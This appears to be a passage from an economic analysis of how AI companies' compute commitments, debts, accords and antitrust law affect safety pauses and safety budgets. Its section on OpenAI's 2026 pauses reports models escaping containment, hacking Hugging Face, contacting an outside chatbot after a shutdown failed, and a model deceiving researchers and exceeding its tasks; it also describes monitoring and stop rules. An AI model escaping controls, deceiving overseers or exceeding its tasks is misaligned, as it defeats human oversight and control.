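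| Tan | when to launch | no, if the rival will launch anyway | yes early on, but it may cause a late rush |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | its speed at every moment | not covered, but a likelier disaster does | yes |
| *Racing to Ruin* | when to stop for good | not covered, but a likelier disaster does | usually |
| Gan | compute for capability research | not covered, but a likelier disaster does, too little | only if companies publish their findings |

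The entries in the third column differ on how one firm's restraint affects the risk. In Tan's model it has no effect, so the disaster doesn't influence the firm's decision. In Gan's, a firm that slows down removes the risk it was adding, but it considers only the benefit to itself. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, restraint can also persuade the rival to hold back, so firms can avoid the risk completely.

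The models reach different conclusions about information because they give firms different kinds of it. Armstrong and colleagues let teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single choice about safety, so a team that learns it is behind can only gamble on less safety. Fudenberg and Koh let firms see what their rivals do and respond, so a firm that cheats can expect retaliation. Tan takes a position between the two, in which monitoring reassures a leader whose rival is far behind, but a laggard that sees the leader about to launch may rush out an unsafe system first.

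The models also disagree about how a lead affects the race. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Jensen and colleagues, a large lead is safe because the leader can give up some of it to work on safety. In Gan's model, the hope of gaining a lead drives the race, and companies slow down when none of them can get one. Both can hold at different times. Companies have reason to hurry while any of them could still take the lead, but a company that already has a lead its rivals can't close has room to be careful.

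## What compute commitments do to pauses and safety budgets

The racing models leave out the bills a company must pay while it slows down. In Gan's model, companies earn nothing until the race ends, so slowing down never leaves one short of cash. Real AI companies owe their suppliers money every month, whether they are training a new model or finding out why the last one misbehaved.

### A 30-day halt

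Anthropic's obligations for the 12 months after September 2026 come to $70.7 billion, or about $194 million a day. If the company left all of its computing capacity idle for 30 days, it would still owe about $5.8 billion for that period.

Because its compute payments are fixed, Anthropic would owe the $5.8 billion whether or not it halted. A halt would also lose it 30 days of sales, worth about $6.7 billion in the slower of Cape Fear's two projections. If Anthropic paid only for the compute it used, it would save the $5.8 billion, and the halt would leave it about $0.9 billion worse off instead of $6.7 billion.

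The daily average also doesn't show how steeply payments rise, since payments to the big cloud companies begin only as capacity arrives. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of its $17.0 billion revenue, or about $107 million a day. If payments climb in a straight line from there, they will reach about $280 million a day by September 2027. Thirty idle days would have wasted about $3.2 billion in the summer of 2026 and would waste about $8.4 billion a year later, so a company that expects to need a pause has a financial reason to take it early.

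A long pause can cost less per day than a short one because it leaves time to cancel compute contracts. From early 2027, Anthropic can leave its SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice, which would cut its bills by about $3.1 billion a month. But SpaceX could then rent the same computers to another developer, in which case Anthropic might not get them back and the industry as a whole would not have slowed down.

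### Stopping training but not sales

A company that stops training can keep serving its customers and use the spare chips to serve more of them. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent. Its research compute cost at most $9.7 billion. If chips moved from research to customers had earned revenue at the same rate, moving about 15% of them would have brought in enough to pay for all the research compute.

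Anthropic would have had to sell about 60% more than it did, and might have had to cut prices to find enough buyers. Still, there was probably some unmet demand, because by the third quarter Anthropic was paying extra for compute at short notice.

Stopping training is less favourable financially if every company does it at once, because they would all be looking for customers for their spare compute. Gan calculates the best common rule that delays the end of the race by no more than 12 months. It cuts capability research from 50% to 7.7% of compute, raises the share left for customers from 45% to 87%, and lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

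If a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%, selling nearly twice as much capacity would lower the price by 28% but still raise revenue by 39%. If the same cut raises sales by less than 1%, revenue would fall, and the companies would have created a glut by pausing.

The larger cost of a training pause comes from releasing the next model late. Suppose a company's model earned $100 million a day at launch and, like the typical leading model that Zhang and colleagues studied, loses half its market share every 12 weeks. Suppose also that the market isn't growing and that a successor would bring the company back to $100 million a day. If the successor is due after 12 weeks but arrives 30 days late, the company earns about $1.3 billion during the delay instead of $2.7 billion. The loss would usually be smaller for a company whose customers have long contracts.

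### Debt and growth targets

A company with no fixed payments would also lose sales if it delayed a model, but it could cut its costs to match. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Part of Google's promised investment in Anthropic also depends on revenue targets, so a late model could cost Anthropic some of that investment as well as sales.

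Interest adds less. If Anthropic borrowed all of the $42 billion that Broadcom has offered at 9%, a month's delay would add about $0.3 billion to the debt. In Gan's formula, a racing company accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts danger by at least 8.3%, assuming a 3% yearly return on money. A 9% return raises that requirement only to 9.8%.

Debt matters more when a lender or investor has to decide whether to provide the next round of money. The shale drillers finished wells early to have something to show their banks, and an AI company that needs new funding could rush a release for the same reason. There is no comparable study of AI companies, but *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) describes how Anthropic published its thoughts on a pause in June 2026, just after raising $65 billion and confidentially submitting a draft of its plan to sell shares. Buntz expected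 public investors to press for quarterly revenue.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI slowed down three times in 2026, which is the best available test of whether commitments prevent a company from stopping.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What it said about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| August | two weeks of some training on models meant for release; its largest planned run for longer | "great cost and delays" to research |
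| 20 September to 1 October | training and evaluation of its most capable models | a competitive cost |
| October | the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | no figure |

The August pause followed a security failure. During internal tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI had also found that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely damaging cyberattacks.

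OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company halted reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error for rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published the statement on 18 August. Many other jobs were waiting for more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those systems first.

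The pause was too short to keep Astra off the market. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and released two more models within weeks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

The September pause was broader. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the controls and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved. OpenAI lost what it had spent on the old run and has not published the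 amount.

OpenAI then cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that in tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI may have lost only about a month of sales from a better model, and it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

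These cases show that a company can stop work worth a lot of money even when it owes its suppliers for the chips. They are weaker evidence about longer pauses. Apart from the large run, each training halt lasted about two weeks, and customers could still use existing models. Both training pauses followed an escape, so they don't show that a company would stop before anything had gone wrong. Outsiders also can't count how often a company considered a delay and decided against it.

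OpenAI's supplier contracts are not public in the way Anthropic's are, so no one can repeat the $194 million calculation for OpenAI. The company said the September decision put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. OpenAI has a reason to stress this harm because it makes its caution look more impressive, but no accounts confirm or contradict the claim.

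In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having a way to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, Buntz reports. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary and published a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The evaluator METR later concluded that the report understated how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating.

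Anthropic's compute commitments and its belief in its safeguards are both possible reasons it didn't stop. Comparing it with OpenAI doesn't settle which mattered more, because OpenAI also had large commitments and both companies were preparing to go public, yet only OpenAI stopped. The most visible difference is that OpenAI had just had a serious public incident.

In November, Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An internal model can still speed up a company's research, but it brings in no customer revenue to help pay for the chips, so fixed commitments make it harder to keep models internal for long.

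### What companies disclose about safety spending

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged the team 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years.

The pledge's wording fixed the amount of compute while OpenAI kept growing. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20% of its 2023 capacity would be only 1.25% of its capacity four years later. OpenAI did not specify in the pledge how it would count the compute or report on it.

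The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%. These accounts came from people who had lost an internal argument, but OpenAI never published figures that would refute them.

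In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses compute equal to about 20% of the compute it monitors, not 20% of all OpenAI's compute. The share varies a lot between kinds of work. The system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. At 20%, if a company with 100 units of capacity uses 30 to run models that need monitoring, the monitors take 6 more, which the company has to find by serving fewer customers or doing less research.

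Monitoring justifies the chips it uses only if it leads to action. Under the August rules, staff must stop the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September the alarm worked but the shutdown failed, so a company could meet a target for safety compute and still fail at a step that takes little compute, such as turning a machine off.

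No leading AI company regularly publishes how much it spends on safety. The figures from Anthropic's filing separate research from serving customers, but they don't divide research between making models more capable and making them safer. That division is also hard to make, since training a model to follow instructions does both. The 5% safety share in Gan's model is an assumption.

Giving a scarce chip to a safety team costs a company the most when customers would pay to use it. At Anthropic's average for the first half of 2026, moving a dollar's worth of compute from customers to safety would have cost the company nearly $7 in sales. Taking it from capability research instead would have slowed that research. A company can put safety ahead of both, at least for a few weeks after an incident, as OpenAI did when it moved safety work to its new secure systems first.

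### Safety budgets in a glut

A glut would make chips easier to get, because chips under take-or-pay contracts would keep arriving after customers had stopped wanting them. A safety team could then use computing time that the company would otherwise waste.

Money would be harder to find. In Cape Fear's slower projection, Anthropic would have $11 billion left after its first year's obligations. If revenue were 10% lower, it would have less than $3 billion, a loss of about three-quarters of the money for everything else, including staff, outside testers and new security systems. The $93.5 billion share sale would protect Anthropic for a while, but a company without such reserves might have to cut spending quickly.

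Spare chips can only partly substitute for safety researchers. In Gan's model, quadrupling the compute for safety research makes safety knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns to compute. This assumption is reasonable if researchers' time is the main limit. Spare chips would be more useful if AI systems could do safety research.

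A company short of cash would also want revenue from its idle chips. It might use them to rush out a model that could win back customers, even if a safety team had asked for the chips first. Overbuilding could help safety most at a company with both spare chips and plenty of money, which may be the position of the hyperscalers.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

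The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Amodei, who had called for a slowdown, said the companies were still discussing how to address the risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December, Reuters reported that the companies must have their safety teams and auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027.

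The accord doesn't limit speed, so each company has as much to gain from hurrying as before. Gan calculates that, in the model, if better audits made safety research 25% more productive and companies kept the same pace, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But greater safety makes speed less dangerous, so companies raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, and the chance falls only to 66%.

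The model leaves out other effects audits might have. An auditor that finds a serious fault could give a company's board a reason to delay a release, and an auditor already working in every company could later check whether they all comply with a shared limit on training. But the companies don't have to publish the results, which weakens both effects.

Common standards may also favour the largest firms. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports concerns that smaller competitors would face compliance costs that big companies can easily absorb. Chen also reports that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for safety laws that do not protect the leading firms from competition.

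In Dixit's model, a leading company can profit from a safety rule that raises its own costs. Suppose firm B's fixed cost of entry is 64. Firm A can't keep B out, so it installs 30 units and makes 450. If a new rule costs each firm 36, B's fixed cost rises to 100. A can now keep B out by installing 40 units, and it makes 764 after paying for the rule. The rule's safety benefits could still outweigh the harm from reduced competition, but a leading company's support for a standard is poor evidence that the standard is strict.

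### Competition law and a joint slowdown

OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone loses ground, and proposes shared thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work. The level of the thresholds and the test for passing them are still undecided. In September, OpenAI had already written in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document their safety before continuing any large reinforcement learning run.

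An agreement of this kind must comply with competition law. American courts treat agreements between competitors on prices or output as illegal almost automatically. They judge joint research and standards more leniently, under a *rule of reason* that weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies this approach to qualifying research ventures and standards groups. Gan suggests separating limits on the pace of research from agreements on price or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

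The separation may be hard to maintain. If companies agree to train more slowly, customers get better models later, which a court could see as a limit on output. Safety is also not a complete defence. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify its ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

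Authorities have also acted against companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they accepted a court order to stop. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Pollution controls protect the public, while a pact on AI would delay technology that might endanger it. But the cases show that broad agreements can slow safety work too.

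AI companies already face lawsuits both over calls to slow development and over continuing it. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. EconoTimes reports that in November, Californian nonprofits sued five groups of developers to stop them building or releasing more capable systems.

A government could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself. American law generally lets competitors lobby together for regulation, even when the rules would reduce competition between them. OpenAI wants to combine collective action by companies with government measures. The pact would be legally safer if Congress wrote it into law, but it still wouldn't cover foreign developers.

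### What shipping cartels suggest about cheating

A legal exemption would not make companies keep to an agreement. The longest record of legal cooperation between rivals on capacity comes from shipping. From the 1870s, companies running scheduled services formed *conferences*, groups that agreed on freight rates and sometimes on how many voyages each member would make or how much cargo it would carry. Many governments, including the United States from 1916, exempted them from competition law.

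Members of shipping conferences cheated anyway. A scheduled ship sails whether or not it is full, so carrying one more load costs little, and a line could profit by secretly refunding part of a large customer's payment to win its cargo. Conferences responded by hiring inspectors to examine members' accounts and by rewarding customers who stayed loyal to the group.

Agreements worked better when members could count what they were sharing. Before the First World War, the main lines carrying migrants across the North Atlantic gave each company a fixed share of the passengers, who were much harder to hide than a private discount. A line that carried more than its share paid lines that had carried less than theirs, which removed much of the gain from exceeding it.

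High rates brought in more ships, from members and outsiders. In the 1990s, Atlantic lines responded by agreeing to leave part of their capacity unused, and the European Commission banned the arrangement in 1994. American conferences lost most of their power after a 1998 law let each line sign confidential contracts with its customers, because members could no longer tell who was undercutting them. The European Union ended the conferences' exemption from competition law in 2008.

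In one respect, a pact to pause AI training would be easier to keep than shipping lines' agreements to raise prices. A line that cheated could lose only its share of the higher price if the agreement collapsed, while a company that secretly resumed training would also raise its own risk of disaster. But secret training would be at least as hard to detect as a private discount, and companies outside the pact could keep training.

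The gain from cheating depends on how long it stays hidden. In Gan's model, a company that secretly gains a month on two equal rivals raises its chance of winning the lead from 33% to only 35%, while a six-month gain raises it to 44%. Inspectors who could detect a hidden training run within weeks would remove most of the temptation to cheat, but they would have to tell it apart from the large amounts of ordinary computing done for customers.

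Idle capacity makes cheating cheaper, as it did for the shipping lines. A megawatt of AI servers costs about $40 million to buy, but the electricity to run it for 30 days costs about $43,000. A company that uses those servers for secret training during a shortage also loses revenue from customers who would have paid for them, whereas in a glut there are no such customers and the secret run costs little more than the electricity. A joint pause would therefore be hardest to enforce after the companies had built too much.
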